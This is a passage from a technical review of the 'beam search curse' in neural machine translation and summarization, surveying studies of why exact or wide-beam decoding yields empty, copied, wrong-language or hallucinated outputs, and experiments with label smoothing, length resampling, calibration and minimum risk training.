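The mode is a single output, so two models could both rank the empty output first but differ greatly in what they rank second to tenth. Wu and colleagues therefore extended exact search to find the ten most probable outputs. Their program keeps the ten best complete outputs found so far and uses the score of the tenth as the bound. Searching a standard test set took about a day on eight graphics processors.

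They then asked whether likelihood puts these ten in the right order. COMET ranks the ten by quality, and each output gets between 9 points for the best and 0 for the worst. If gⱼ is the number of points for the output that the model ranks in position j, the total is

g₁ / log₂ 2 + g₂ / log₂ 3 + … + g₁₀ / log₂ 11

The formula gives more weight to the top positions, and dividing by the total for a perfect order caps the score at 100%. A random order averages about 80%, and the base Transformer scored 80.2% on English to German. Among the ten most likely outputs, the more probable ones were no more likely to be good translations.

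For 200 translations sampled from the model, however, ranking by likelihood was clearly better than chance. Likelihood can thus separate good translations from bad ones over a broad range, but not among those with the very highest scores. Beam search and exact search both look for the highest-scoring outputs, so they rely on likelihood where it is least informative.

Wu and colleagues show ten German outputs for one English sentence as an example. The empty output came first, and the best translation came tenth. Most of the others began much like the reference, but those in sixth and ninth place were much shorter.

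They also measured how often the mode was empty in different versions of the English-to-German model. With the base Transformer, it was empty for 64.7% of sentences. Doubling the width of the layers reduced this to 44.7%. Training without label smoothing, a method that reserves a little probability for every wrong token, reduced it to 34.9%. When they added machine translations of the training sentences to the training data, 0.9% of the modes were empty.

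The model with the added machine translations almost never ranked the blank first, but it still ordered its ten best outputs only slightly better than chance. It scored 81.9% on sentences originally written in English and 82.4% on those originally written in German. Counting blanks therefore misses many cases in which the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one.

The same paper compares the ten outputs from exact search with ten from beam search. It uses a second measure that combines the order of the outputs with their COMET scores, where 0 means average quality and 100 means consistently strong translations. For a base Transformer translating Chinese into English, the exact outputs scored −74.7 and the beam search outputs 19.5. Ranking by likelihood put both lists in close to random order, at 81.4% and 80.8%, so beam search scored higher because it found better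 translations.

### Summarization

No one appears to have published results of exact search on summarization. In *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* (2015), Rush, Chopra and Weston explained that exact decoding was possible in theory for their early system, because each word depended on only a fixed number of preceding words. But the computation grows with the size of the vocabulary raised to the power of that number. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a window of two words, this is about a billion combinations for each position in the summary. They used beam search instead. A later survey, *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018), also calls exact search intractable in practice.

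Jinnai, Morimura and Honda (2023), in *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation*, studied both translation and summarization but ran exact search only on translation. On the first 100 sentences of each of two test sets, exact search produced much shorter translations with lower BLEU scores. For summarization, they compared only variants of beam search. Widening an ordinary beam from 5 to 20 lowered ROUGE-L from 40.6 to 39.9 on one news dataset and from 35.1 to 35.0 on another.

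It is therefore unknown how often the most probable summary is empty. The mode is empty more often for long translations than for short ones, and the same might be true of summaries, but the task also matters. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) found that the mode is almost never empty in word inflection, where a model produces forms such as plurals and past tenses.

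### Whether search errors hide a model error

Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that search errors had been hiding a serious model error. For more than 1,100 sentences, the model gave an empty translation a higher probability than the one beam search returned. An empty translation is worse than almost any other, so these are model errors by definition.

It is less clear that the model's probabilities are badly wrong. Exact search returns a blank whenever that is the most probable output, whether its probability is 50% or 0.1%. The 1,100 blanks are therefore consistent with Eikema and Aziz's argument that the problem lies more in searching for the mode than in the model.

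If exact search does harm only by exposing a fault in the model, it should be safe to use on a model without that fault. Stahlberg and Kumar trained translation models with a different loss, under which several good translations can all have a high probability. With one setting of this loss, exact search scored 39.1 BLEU from German to English, and a beam of 4 scored 39.3. In the other five directions, exact search lost between 0.6 and 2.3 points, far less than with standard training. These smaller losses support the claim that the fault is in the model.

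But the setting that worked best with exact search did not give the best translations overall. Other settings of the same loss scored slightly higher with a narrow beam, even though they made more search errors and had worse modes. From Lithuanian to English, for example, a beam of 4 scored 28.9 with the setting chosen for translation quality and 27.9 with the one that suited exact search. Stahlberg and Kumar conclude that the simple division into search errors and model errors does not fully explain how beam search works.

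Some researchers partly credit beam search itself for the quality of its output. *Thesis proposal* (2024), a research plan on the diversity of machine-generated text, notes that Clara Meister and colleagues call this the "beam search blessing". They suggest that a narrow beam favours sentences that spread information evenly, with few very improbable words, and that people prefer such sentences.

Jinnai and colleagues tested a lookahead search, which ranks each partial output by its current score plus the best score it could gain over the next few tokens. With no lookahead this is beam search, and with unlimited lookahead it is exact search. On 100 English-to-French sentences, looking two tokens ahead gave the best BLEU score, and looking three ahead gave a smaller gain. The outputs were more probable than those of ordinary beam search but hardly any shorter. They also spread information less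 evenly, so evenness alone can't explain the improvement.

If this result holds on larger test sets, some search errors lower translation quality, and removing them can help as long as the search does not also move towards shorter outputs. However, at a beam width of 5, looking two tokens ahead took 54 seconds per sentence, compared with 2 seconds for ordinary beam search.

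## Why the most probable output is often too short

Every added token lowers an output's likelihood, which favors short outputs. Peter Brown and colleagues complained of this bias in statistical translation as early as 1990. But the bias alone does not explain why Stahlberg and Byrne's model ranked an empty output first for 51.8% of sentences, because a well-trained model could offset it by giving the end token almost no probability at the first position.

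In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) asked why training doesn't stop models from preferring blank translations. They removed every sentence pair with an empty side from their English and German training data, but with a beam of 512, the models still returned a blank for about half of 200 test sentences.

The most probable output is often too short partly because a small misjudgment of the end token's probability barely raises the training loss. Suppose the model gives the end token a probability of 0.0001 at the first position, leaving 0.9999 for all the other tokens. This adds about 0.0001 to the loss for that sentence, while the loss for a 20-word translation in Shi and colleagues' experiment was around 8. Training therefore does little to lower the end token's probability. But beam search compares the empty translation with individual complete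 translations, each of which may be even less probable.

Such results can mean that the model is wrong about the data, or that the most probable output would be poor even if the model matched the data perfectly. Better training would fix only the first problem.

### Local and global margins

Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016) gave an early derivation of this bias toward short outputs in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*. They had built a model to suggest chat replies, and its suggestions were too short even after training on billions of examples.

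They compare a correct reply, y⁺, with an incorrect reply, y⁻, that is only one token long. The correct reply wins if its log-likelihood is higher, and the difference has two parts:

log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x) = m_L + m_R

The local margin, m_L, is the log-probability of the correct first token minus that of the incorrect one. The other part, m_R, is the sum of the log-probabilities of all later tokens in the correct reply. It is always negative and usually falls further as the reply gets longer. The whole sum is the global margin. If only two tokens are possible at the first position, the training loss for the correct reply is

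log(1 + e^(−m_L)) − m_R

Only the first term separates the correct reply from the incorrect one, and it quickly approaches zero as the local margin grows. It is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at 10. If m_R is −8, the correct reply needs a local margin above 8 to score higher than the incorrect one, but raising the margin from 5 to 10 reduces the loss by less than 0.007. Regularization, which penalizes large parameter values during training, can easily outweigh such a small gain.

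Sountsov and Sarawagi demonstrated this with artificial sequences. In their data, 60% of sequences began with 1, and 90% of those continued with only 1s. The other 40% consisted of a single 0. The all-1s sequence therefore had a probability of 54% at any length, compared with 40% for the single 0. Without regularization, the standard model learned the correct margin. With a moderate regularization penalty, it could no longer rank the all-1s sequence first once that sequence was longer than two tokens.

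Multiplying token probabilities therefore does not by itself cause the bias toward short outputs. Sountsov and Sarawagi agree that with unlimited data and capacity, the standard model would represent every length faithfully. They attribute the bias to errors in the model, and predict that it will grow with the length of the correct output and the strength of regularization.

But their derivation also covers a case in which the model is right. "How are you?" has many good answers, and a model that gives each of them its true probability will have a very negative m_R for every one. Their tests on Reddit comments and film subtitles can't separate the two cases, because any prediction that differed from the reply a person had actually written counted as wrong, even if it was a good reply. Among wrong predictions at a beam width of 15, the local margin was positive but the global margin negative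 for 27% on Reddit and 21% on subtitles.

### Probability that a model cannot take back

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, start from the related fact that the probabilities of all continuations of a given opening must add up to one. If the model overestimates the probability of an opening, nothing that comes later can reduce the combined probability of the outputs that begin with it, a problem called label bias.

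Their example is a system that translates "un hélicoptère" one word at a time. Given only "un", it assigns "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. After "a", it divides the probability equally among "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird", so each phrase ends up with 0.2. After "an", the only option is "autogyro", so "an autogyro" keeps the full 0.4. It is therefore the most probable translation, even though "a" was the more probable first word.

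The end token is the extreme case, because nothing can follow it and so its probability is never divided among continuations. Murray and Chiang describe its score as a budget for the rest of the translation. For a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in pairs rowing, the empty translation had a log-probability of −10.1, or a probability of about 1 in 24,000. The correct translation was already less probable than that by the third step.

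The blank output ranked 622nd among the candidates at the first step, so a beam narrower than 622 would have pruned it there. If this early pruning is what keeps blanks out, quality should fall sharply once the beam is wide enough to keep them. Murray and Chiang's Russian-to-English system scored 24.9 BLEU at width 10 and 22.5 at width 150, but only 3.7 at width 1,000, where 37.3% of its outputs were blank.

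They also expected the effect to be worse in models trained on less data, because those models make poorer estimates. Their results are mixed. When the beam width increased from 10 to 150, the system lost 2.4 BLEU points if trained on all the data, 3.6 if trained on half and 1.9 if trained on a tenth.

Researchers disagree about whether label bias is the right diagnosis. Sountsov and Sarawagi had already argued that the standard proofs apply only to models that receive the input bit by bit, like the helicopter system, which must translate "un" before it receives "hélicoptère". Eikema and Aziz make the same objection. An ordinary translation model receives the whole source first, and a product of token probabilities can represent any distribution over outputs exactly.

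Murray and Chiang acknowledge that their models have access to the whole source sentence, but reply that a model can still assign the wrong probability to the opening words of a translation. This is a weaker claim than the term "label bias" suggests. If a model's early probabilities are accurate, they need no revision, so being unable to revise them can only preserve an error that has another cause.

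### Label smoothing

Label smoothing provides one such cause. During training, it replaces the true probability q of each token with the target

(1 − α) × q + α / V

where V is the size of the vocabulary and α is usually 0.1. With 32,000 tokens, the target never falls below 0.1 / 32,000, or about 3.1 in a million. This floor also applies to the end token at the first position. A translation whose tokens have an average probability of 0.6 falls below the floor at 25 tokens, because 0.6²⁵ is about 2.8 in a million. From that point on, the blank is more probable.

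Label smoothing also caps a token's target probability at about 0.9, even when the token is certain to come next, as Liang, Wang and Cao (2022) point out in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*. By 121 tokens, a translation made up entirely of such tokens is less probable than the blank translation, whatever the source sentence is. For ordinary translations, they show that smoothing works roughly like a penalty of log 0.9, or −0.105, on every token, which divides the probability of a 30-token translation by about 24.

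These calculations assume a model that reproduces the smoothed targets exactly, which real models don't. In Shi and colleagues' German-to-English model, the least probable first token had a probability of about 2 in 100 million, far below the floor, while the end token had a probability of about 80 in a million, well above it. The table compares this model with one trained without smoothing. The third row multiplies the per-token average by 20, as Shi and colleagues do in their example.

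| German to English | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the blank | −8.94 | −9.41 |
| Average log-probability per token of the reference | −0.40 | −0.51 |
| Log-probability of a 20-word translation | −8.0 | −10.2 |
| Blank outputs at beam width 512 | 43.0% | 52.5% |

Smoothing made the blank slightly less probable, although the floor would suggest the opposite. The blank still overtook the 20-word translation because smoothing lowered the translation's score more. The difference of 0.11 per token is close to the penalty that Liang and colleagues derived.

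This account predicts that the harm from smoothing will grow with sentence length and beam width. Smoothing should not affect greedy search, because it doesn't change the order of the tokens within a single step. At a beam of 200, an unsmoothed English-to-German model did better than a smoothed one on long sentences and worse on short ones, as expected.

But smoothing can't be the whole explanation. When the beam width increased from 4 to 200, Liang and colleagues' four smoothed systems lost 1.1 to 5.8 BLEU points, but the unsmoothed ones also lost 0.8 to 3.8. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) reports that smoothing usually increased how often the empty output scored higher than the beam search output, though this rarely happened with some smoothed models for German and English. Models that can give a token a probability of exactly zero had the problem much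 less often.

### One end token for every length

Shi and colleagues propose a second reason for the blank translation's high score. No translation in their training data begins with the end token, so that token should be among the least probable first tokens. Yet even without smoothing, it was between about 100,000 and 115 million times more probable than the least probable first token, depending on the language pair.

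"Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs" traces the high probability of empty translations partly to the use of the same end token for every length. The network stores one fixed list of numbers for each token and compares it with its current internal state to produce a score. The end token's numbers have to work after five words in one sentence and after thirty in another, so some probability also goes to positions where no training sentence ended, including the first.

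If this is right, more probability should spill over to blank translations when a translation's length is harder to predict from its source's length. English-to-German lengths were about as uncertain as a choice among 27 equally likely options, and Japanese-to-Chinese lengths as a choice among 12. Without smoothing, a beam of 512 returned blanks for 42.5% of the English sentences and 2.0% of the Japanese ones. But the datasets also differ in other ways. When Shi and colleagues removed unusual lengths from the English-German data until the uncertainty was also equivalent to about 12 options, the model still returned blanks for 20.0% of the sentences.

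They then gave each output length its own end token, which reduced the share of blank outputs in German-to-English translation from 52.5% to 2.5%. They also exempted the new end tokens from label smoothing, which may have contributed to the drop. But removing smoothing entirely had lowered the share only to 43.0%, so the separate end tokens probably account for most of the improvement.

### Probability divided among good wordings

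Even a perfect model's most probable output, its mode, can be a bad translation. Suppose a sentence has 20 places where the translator can choose freely between two equally good words. There are then 2²⁰, or about a million, good translations, each with a probability of about one in a million. If an empty translation has a probability of 1 in 100,000, it is the mode, about ten times as probable as any single good translation. Yet random sampling from the model would produce an empty translation only about once in 100,000 draws.

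Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, work out how rare bad outputs must be to avoid this. Suppose there are N equally likely good outputs and M equally likely bad ones, and the bad ones make up a share ε of the data. A bad output is the mode whenever

ε > M / (N + M)

If there are 20 good translations and 10 bad ones, the most probable output is good as long as less than a third of the data is bad. But a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable abstracts. With 10 bad outputs, the bad fraction of the data would then have to be below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰, which no real dataset could achieve.

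The bad outputs are the most probable because there are so few of them. A source sentence has only one blank translation and one exact copy, so the probability of each is not split among variants. Real data contain such cases. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) discusses empty sequences in Europarl, a collection of translated European Parliament proceedings.

Other kinds of noise harm random sampling but leave the mode intact. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A randomly sampled story contains ten errors on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000 (they misstate it as 10⁻¹⁰⁰). But each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not, so the most probable story has no errors. Searching for the mode can therefore make sense even when the mode is very improbable.

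This explanation predicts that longer sentences should have blank modes more often, even if the blank itself becomes less probable, because the number of good translations grows so quickly with length. Yoshida and colleagues found this pattern in a public Chinese-to-English model, whose mode was blank for 57.7% of sentences. As the source got longer, the probability of the blank declined moderately, but the mode was blank more often.

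The problem should also disappear when an input has few good outputs. In grammar correction, where most sentences have only a few good corrections, Stahlberg and colleagues found that the model gave its best candidate an average probability of 40%.

### Judging a model by its samples

Eikema and Aziz use the same spread of probability to question how researchers evaluate translation models. Training fits a whole distribution, and the mode is a single point in it. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but almost every real sequence contains around 60. Anyone who judged the coin by its mode would conclude that it never lands tails. Similarly, a short mode does not show that a model underestimates the average length of translations.

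Eikema and Aziz drew random translations from their models to see what the models had learned. They had trained the models without label smoothing to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, in both directions. On held-out data, the samples were reasonably close in length to human translations, while beam search outputs were usually shorter. The samples also matched the word choice and word order of the training data better than the beam search outputs did.

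The table gives the range across the six directions for 1,000 samples per sentence. The held-out sentences come from the same sources as the training data, and the test sentences come from separate test sets.

| Result from 1,000 samples | Held-out data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences for which every sample was different | 3.3% to 37.0% | 41.5% to 87.3% |
| Sentences whose beam search output appeared | 54.3% to 92.2% | 4.8% to 49.3% |
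| Sentences for which a blank appeared | 7.2% to 29.1% | 2.8% to 33.3% |

On the test data, the distinct samples together covered at most 9.1% of the probability on average, and less than 1% for Nepali and Sinhala. Because the samples left out so much of the distribution, Eikema and Aziz regard the mode as essentially arbitrary.

Among inputs that produced an empty output at all, it appeared an average of only 1.2 times in 1,000 samples. Across all the held-out data, that is roughly one empty output in every 3,000 to 12,000 samples, which is rare enough to support the view that the empty output reveals little about the model as a whole.

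The quality of the samples is less reassuring. If a model matched human translators perfectly, a random sample should be as good as a human translation. On English-to-German news, single samples averaged 20.5 on METEOR, a word-matching score, while beam search outputs averaged 34.9. Some of this gap may only reflect less common wording in the samples, and Eikema and Aziz did not score a second human translation to show how much. But 14 points is a large gap, and many of the samples probably contained real mistakes.

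### A wrong model or an unsuitable mode

The strongest evidence that the models are wrong comes from Shi and colleagues' training data. Their unsmoothed German-to-English model gave a blank translation a typical probability of about 1 in 7,600. At that rate, the 4.5 million training pairs should have included around 590 blanks, but they contained none. Contaminated data can't explain this, because a perfect model of these data would give a blank translation zero probability.

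Liang and colleagues ran a more general check by adding up the probabilities of the top 200 beam search outputs for each sentence and counting how often the human reference was among them. The two figures should agree if the model is accurate. For English to French with smoothing, the outputs had a combined probability of 2.5%, but 9.5% of the references were among them. The smoothed model therefore gave these translations much too little probability.

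Without smoothing, the figures were 9.8% and 9.4%. By this measure the unsmoothed model was nearly right, yet its BLEU score fell from 38.9 at beam width 4 to 35.5 at width 200. This is some of the better evidence that the mode is unsuitable, but it is not conclusive, since the total for 200 outputs can be right even if the model divides it badly among them.

Those who think the mode is unsuitable disagree about what to do. Eikema and Aziz want to stop searching for it and choose translations using the whole distribution. Yoshida and colleagues think that a good mode often lies just beneath the bad one. When they fixed the output length, testing lengths of up to 12 tokens, the most probable Chinese-to-English translations were nearly always fluent as long as the length allowed a complete sentence. But a fluent translation can still be a bad one, and in Wu and colleagues' experiments, ranking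 the ten most probable translations by likelihood was little better than ranking them at random.

The perfect model in these arguments is hypothetical. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, notes that the true distribution of text generally lies outside the set of distributions a network can represent, so training can only find a close approximation. He adds that high probability means a text is typical, not that it is correct.

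The two problems make each other worse. An error of 1 in 10,000 in the probability of a blank would be harmless in grammar correction, where the best candidate has a probability of around 40%. In translation, the same error can make the blank the most probable output, because so many good translations share the probability. To prevent this in the example with 20 free choices, the model would have to keep the blank's probability below one in a million. With 40 free choices, the limit would be about one in a trillion, and errors that small barely affect the training loss.

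## Experiments that changed the data, the training or the task

All the explanations in the previous section predict that wide beams return worse text, so testing more beam widths cannot decide between them. Researchers therefore changed one suspected cause at a time, in the training data, the training method or the task, and checked whether the decline grew, shrank or disappeared. Their results show that overly short text is only one of several kinds of bad output that a wider search finds.

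### Copied source sentences

Translation systems need so much training data that developers add sentence pairs collected from the web, some of which are faulty. Ott and colleagues found that in 1.1% to 2.0% of the pairs in two standard datasets, the translation was largely a copy of the source. They noticed the problem when they plotted random outputs by log-likelihood and BLEU. One cluster had extremely high likelihood and extremely low BLEU because the model had repeated the English sentence instead of translating it into French.

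Their English-to-French system returned copies of the source sentence 2.6% of the time at beam width 1, 2.9% at width 5, 3.2% at width 10 and 3.5% at width 20. To test whether copies in the training data harm wide beams in particular, they took 270,000 English–German pairs that contained no copies, replaced a random share of the translations with the source sentence, and trained new models. With 1% copies, BLEU at width 20 was 3.3 points lower than with none. With 10%, BLEU fell by more than half at every width except 1.

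Wide beams copy the source more often because a copy starts with improbable words, so a narrow beam prunes it. The outputs that Cohen and Beck examined also had improbable beginnings. The English-to-French model gave the first source word a low probability, about equal to the share of copies in its training data, but after about three copied words, each further word was almost certain.

The model's estimate of how often copies occur was therefore roughly right, and even a perfect model could rank a copy first. But Ott and colleagues found that their models spread probability too widely. Two human translations of the same English sentence into French scored 44.5 BLEU against each other on average, while two random outputs from the model scored 28.6. This lowers the probability of each good translation, so a copy is more likely to rank first.

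They then tried to remove the copies, using a larger English–German dataset. One method filtered the training data from 5.9 million pairs to 4 million. The other kept the same model but discarded any finished output that shared at least half its words with the source. Both methods greatly reduced the decline in BLEU at wide beams, and combining them worked best. The filter probably removed other faulty pairs too, so discarding copied outputs is a more specific test of the effect of copying. With a model trained only on the 270,000 copy-free pairs, BLEU rose as the beam widened.

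Copying may not explain the whole curse. Ott and colleagues used length normalization by default, which had already removed much of the advantage of short outputs. They claim only that faulty data are at least partly responsible.

Two of their other results rule out simpler explanations. The first explanation is that BLEU penalizes good translations that differ from the reference. On 500 English sentences, widening the beam from 5 to 200 lowered the BLEU score of the French translations from 41.6 to 33.5 with one reference, and from 81.5 to 65.8 with ten. Both scores fell by about 19%, so the extra references did not reduce the relative decline.

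Selecting for likelihood can lower BLEU even without beam search, so the fault does not lie only in the way beam search builds outputs from left to right. Ott and colleagues also drew up to 10,000 random translations per sentence and kept the most probable one. As the number of samples grew, BLEU eventually fell, even though the chosen translations became only slightly shorter.

### Translations in the wrong language

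A multilingual translation system uses one network for many languages and takes the name of the desired language as part of its input. It can translate between two languages that never appeared together in training, as long as each appeared with English. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (Yang, Lee and Tadepalli, 2024) tested a Transformer on such pairs and checked its outputs with a language identification program.

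| Direction | Beam width | BLEU | Outputs in the wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to French | 5 | 17.3 | 23.1% |
| German to French | 10 | 16.1 | 31.7% |
| German to French | 20 | 14.3 | 41.4% |
| Czech to German | 5 | 15.4 | 12.3% |
| Czech to German | 10 | 15.0 | 17.4% |
| Czech to German | 20 | 14.2 | 22.0% |

Almost all the wrong-language outputs were in English or the source language. For German to French, English outputs rose from 11.8% at width 5 to 18.5% at width 20, and German outputs rose from 11.1% to 22.8%. The source-language outputs were mostly near-copies of the input, the same error that Ott and colleagues had found, but at a much higher rate. The English outputs were real translations into the wrong language. The share of wrong-language outputs varied greatly by translation direction. For German to Romanian, it was only 1.6% at width 5 and 1.9% at width 20.

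Yang and colleagues trace, step by step, how a system translated "Nous avons maintenant une excellente relation" into German. The system gave "Wir" a probability of about 33% as the first word and "We" about 3%. At width 5, the English candidates dropped out by the fourth step, and the system returned a correct German sentence. At width 20, they survived, and the remaining English words were so probable that "We now have an excellent relationship" had a higher log-likelihood than the German sentence (−5.70 against −5.73). The two sentences have the same number of tokens, so length does not explain the result.

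To prevent this, Yang and colleagues added the language identification program's score to the likelihood at each step. From German to French, the share of outputs in the wrong language fell to about 1%, and BLEU was 20.7 at widths 5 and 20. From Czech to German, BLEU was 16.2 at both widths. The added score does not measure length or accuracy, so wrong-language outputs probably caused nearly all of the decline. However, they did not test beams wider than 20, where other errors might have appeared.

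### Too few long training sentences

Provilkov and Malinin (2021), in *Multi-Sentence Resampling*, examined whether the lengths of the training sentences cause early endings. They trained a Transformer on 232,000 French–English pairs and ran it at beam widths from 1 to 800. With plain likelihood, quality dropped substantially as the beam grew, but it did not drop with length normalization.

They then compared the outputs at widths 5 and 400 to find which sentences caused the decline. They counted an output as an early ending if the wide beam returned only the beginning of the narrow beam's output, such as "I can" in place of "I can do this tomorrow if you wait."

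| Change from width 5 to width 400 | Share of sentences | BLEU at width 5 | BLEU at width 400 | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or better | 90% | 38.83 | 39.29 | +0.41 |
| Early ending | 3% | 38.71 | 0.13 | −1.16 |
| Worse in another way | 7% | 36.70 | 30.75 | −0.42 |

Early endings affected only 3% of sentences but caused nearly three-quarters of the loss in BLEU. These shares are approximate because BLEU for a whole test set is not an average over sentences. The remaining quarter still matters because it comes from outputs that were not simply cut off.

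The sentences that ended early were unusually long. Their translations averaged 53.8 tokens at width 5, compared with 24.5 for the whole test set. Fewer than 10% of the training sentences had more than 50 tokens, and Provilkov and Malinin argue that a model trained mostly on short sentences overestimates the probability of stopping early. But long translations also have lower likelihoods, so they would be more vulnerable to early stopping even with balanced data.

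A comparison with speech recognition helps to separate the two explanations. Provilkov and Malinin trained nearly the same network to transcribe recordings, using a dataset with many more long examples than the translation data. A wide beam began to harm output at about 30 tokens in translation and about 60 in transcription. The threshold seems to depend on the training data, although the two tasks differ in other ways.

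One experiment changed the lengths of the training examples to test directly whether they explained the decline in translation quality at wide beams. Each new example joined one to four randomly chosen source sentences, with their translations joined in the same order, which made the average example about two and a half times as long. Quality then declined much more slowly as the beam widened, and the new French-to-English model scored better at width 800 than the original did at any width. The improvement at wide beams was smaller on a larger English–German dataset.

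It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from length alone, because joining sentences also gives the model examples in which a full stop does not end the output, and creates many new combinations of text. The method raised scores at ordinary beam widths too, so it probably improved the model in other ways. In another test, Provilkov and Malinin repeated the long sentences more often, which changed the mix of lengths without adding new text. This helped only slightly, which they attribute to the lack of variety among the repeated sentences.

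### A penalty for early endings

Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho (2021), in *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, left the training data alone and changed the loss. They start from the correct translation y₁ to yₙ and ask, at each position t before the last, whether the model finds it more probable to stop there than to finish the sentence:

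P(end token | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) > P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

The oversmoothing rate is the share of positions where this inequality holds. In the invented "Guten Morgen" model from the introduction, the reference "good morning" has two such positions to check. At the start, the probability of stopping is 0.25 and the probability of finishing the reference is 0.216, so the inequality holds. After "good", the probabilities are 0 and 0.54, so it does not hold. The oversmoothing rate is therefore 50%.

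Kulikov and colleagues trained real translation models further with a penalty at every position where the inequality held or almost held. The penalty grows with the difference between the logarithms of the two sides. At its strongest setting, it lowered the rate from 34% to 3% in the model with the lowest initial rate and from 56% to 17% in the model with the highest.

The models' ability to predict the next token of a human translation hardly changed. Two models can therefore fit human translations almost equally well but assign very different probabilities to early endings. This supports the argument that ordinary training does little to correct errors in those probabilities.

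With a strong penalty, output length stayed roughly constant as the beam widened. BLEU still declined at wide beams, but by less. Something other than shorter outputs must therefore have caused most of the remaining loss.

The penalty did not clearly improve results at narrow widths, which Kulikov and colleagues describe as a mystery. The reason may be that a narrow beam already prunes most early endings, as Stahlberg and Byrne's beam of 10 did with empty outputs.

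### Correcting the token probabilities

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. About 80% of the tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct. In *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, Kumar and Sarawagi (2019) measured the calibration of six published models and found errors in all of them. The end token was the worst calibrated. In one English-to-German model, end tokens with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95 were correct only 60% of the time.

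The errors appeared even when the models received the correct previous tokens from a human translation, so a model continuing its own mistakes cannot be their only cause.

Poor calibration can make beam search choose the wrong output even if the model ranks the tokens at each position correctly. In an example from Kumar and Sarawagi, the correct output is "That's awesome". The model gives "That's" a probability of 0.6 and "It's" 0.4, when the true values are 0.7 and 0.3. After "That's", "awesome" has a probability of 0.6, and after "It's", "ok" has 0.91. A beam of 2 therefore returns "It's ok", which has a probability of 0.364, over "That's awesome", which has 0.360. With the true values, "That's awesome" would have the higher probability, 0.420 to 0.273. Greedy search returns "That's awesome" in both cases.

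One experiment added a small correction to the trained model's probability for each token. The correction accounts for how uncertain the model is about which source words to use, and it lowers the end token's probability while much of the source remains untranslated. The table shows how much BLEU changed from the narrowest beam to the widest.

| Model | Beam widths | Change before correction | Change after correction |
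|---|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese, recurrent | 10 to 80 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| English–German, recurrent, 4 layers | 10 to 80 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| English–German, recurrent, 8 layers | 10 to 80 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| German–English, recurrent, Google design | 10 to 80 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| German–English, recurrent, standard design | 10 to 80 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| English–German, Transformer | 4 to 12 | −1.2 | −0.4 |

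The decline shrank in five of the six models. But most of the differences are only a few tenths of a point, and Kumar and Sarawagi made the comparison on a dataset they had also used to fit the correction. The correction also gives the decoder new information about how much of the source it has covered, so some of the improvement may come from that information rather than from better calibration.

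The Transformer complicates their explanation. The recurrent models gave the end token too much probability, but the Transformer gave it too little, and its score still declined. An average over all positions can hide the most important errors, because a tiny excess of probability at the first position is enough to produce a blank output.

### Training on whole translations

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training, in which a model continues from a human translator's words, and use, in which it continues from its own. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether it contributes to the curse by using minimum risk training, in which the model learns from translations that it has generated itself. For each source sentence, the program samples four translations and compares each with the reference y. It then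 adjusts the model to reduce the expected loss:

risk = sum over the samples of P(sample | x) × (1 − BLEU of the sample against y)

Here the probabilities of the four samples add up to 1, so the model learns to move probability towards the samples with better BLEU scores.

Wang and Sennrich trained German-to-English models on medical text and tested them on computing, law, the Koran and film subtitles. The models often hallucinated on this unfamiliar text, meaning they produced fluent English unrelated to the source. One translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it." Two native German speakers counted these errors. The table gives the average BLEU score on unfamiliar text, with the share of translations that were hallucinations in brackets.

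| Training | Width 1 | Width 4 | Width 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label smoothing | 8.9 (28%) | 9.7 (35%) | 9.3 (37%) |
| With minimum risk training | 9.1 (24%) | 10.2 (29%) | 9.9 (33%) |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.6 (27%) | 11.2 (33%) | 9.4 (39%) |
| With minimum risk training | 11.3 (24%) | 12.0 (26%) | 10.9 (32%) |

In all four cases, hallucinations became more common as the beam widened. To find out why, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities of correct translations with those of random medical sentences of the same length. The ordinary model gave higher probabilities to the correct translations only for the first few tokens, after which the two were about equal. Once a wide beam has kept an unrelated opening, the later tokens therefore do little to lower its score relative to a correct translation.

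Minimum risk training widened the gap between correct and random sentences and reduced hallucinations at every beam width. With label smoothing, it reduced the drop in BLEU between widths 4 and 50 from 1.8 points to 1.1. Without smoothing, the drop was 0.4 points with ordinary training and 0.3 with minimum risk training, so there was little to correct. In this experiment, smoothing affected the drop more than the training method did.

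The evidence that exposure bias is the cause is also indirect. Minimum risk training exposes the model to its own outputs, but it also rewards BLEU directly, and either change could explain the improvement. The hallucination rates at widths 1 and 50 come from only 200 translations per system, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance. Ott and colleagues report that models trained with similar losses on whole translations performed much like their ordinary models, so this kind of training probably does not solve the problem of copies.

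### Tasks with fewer acceptable outputs

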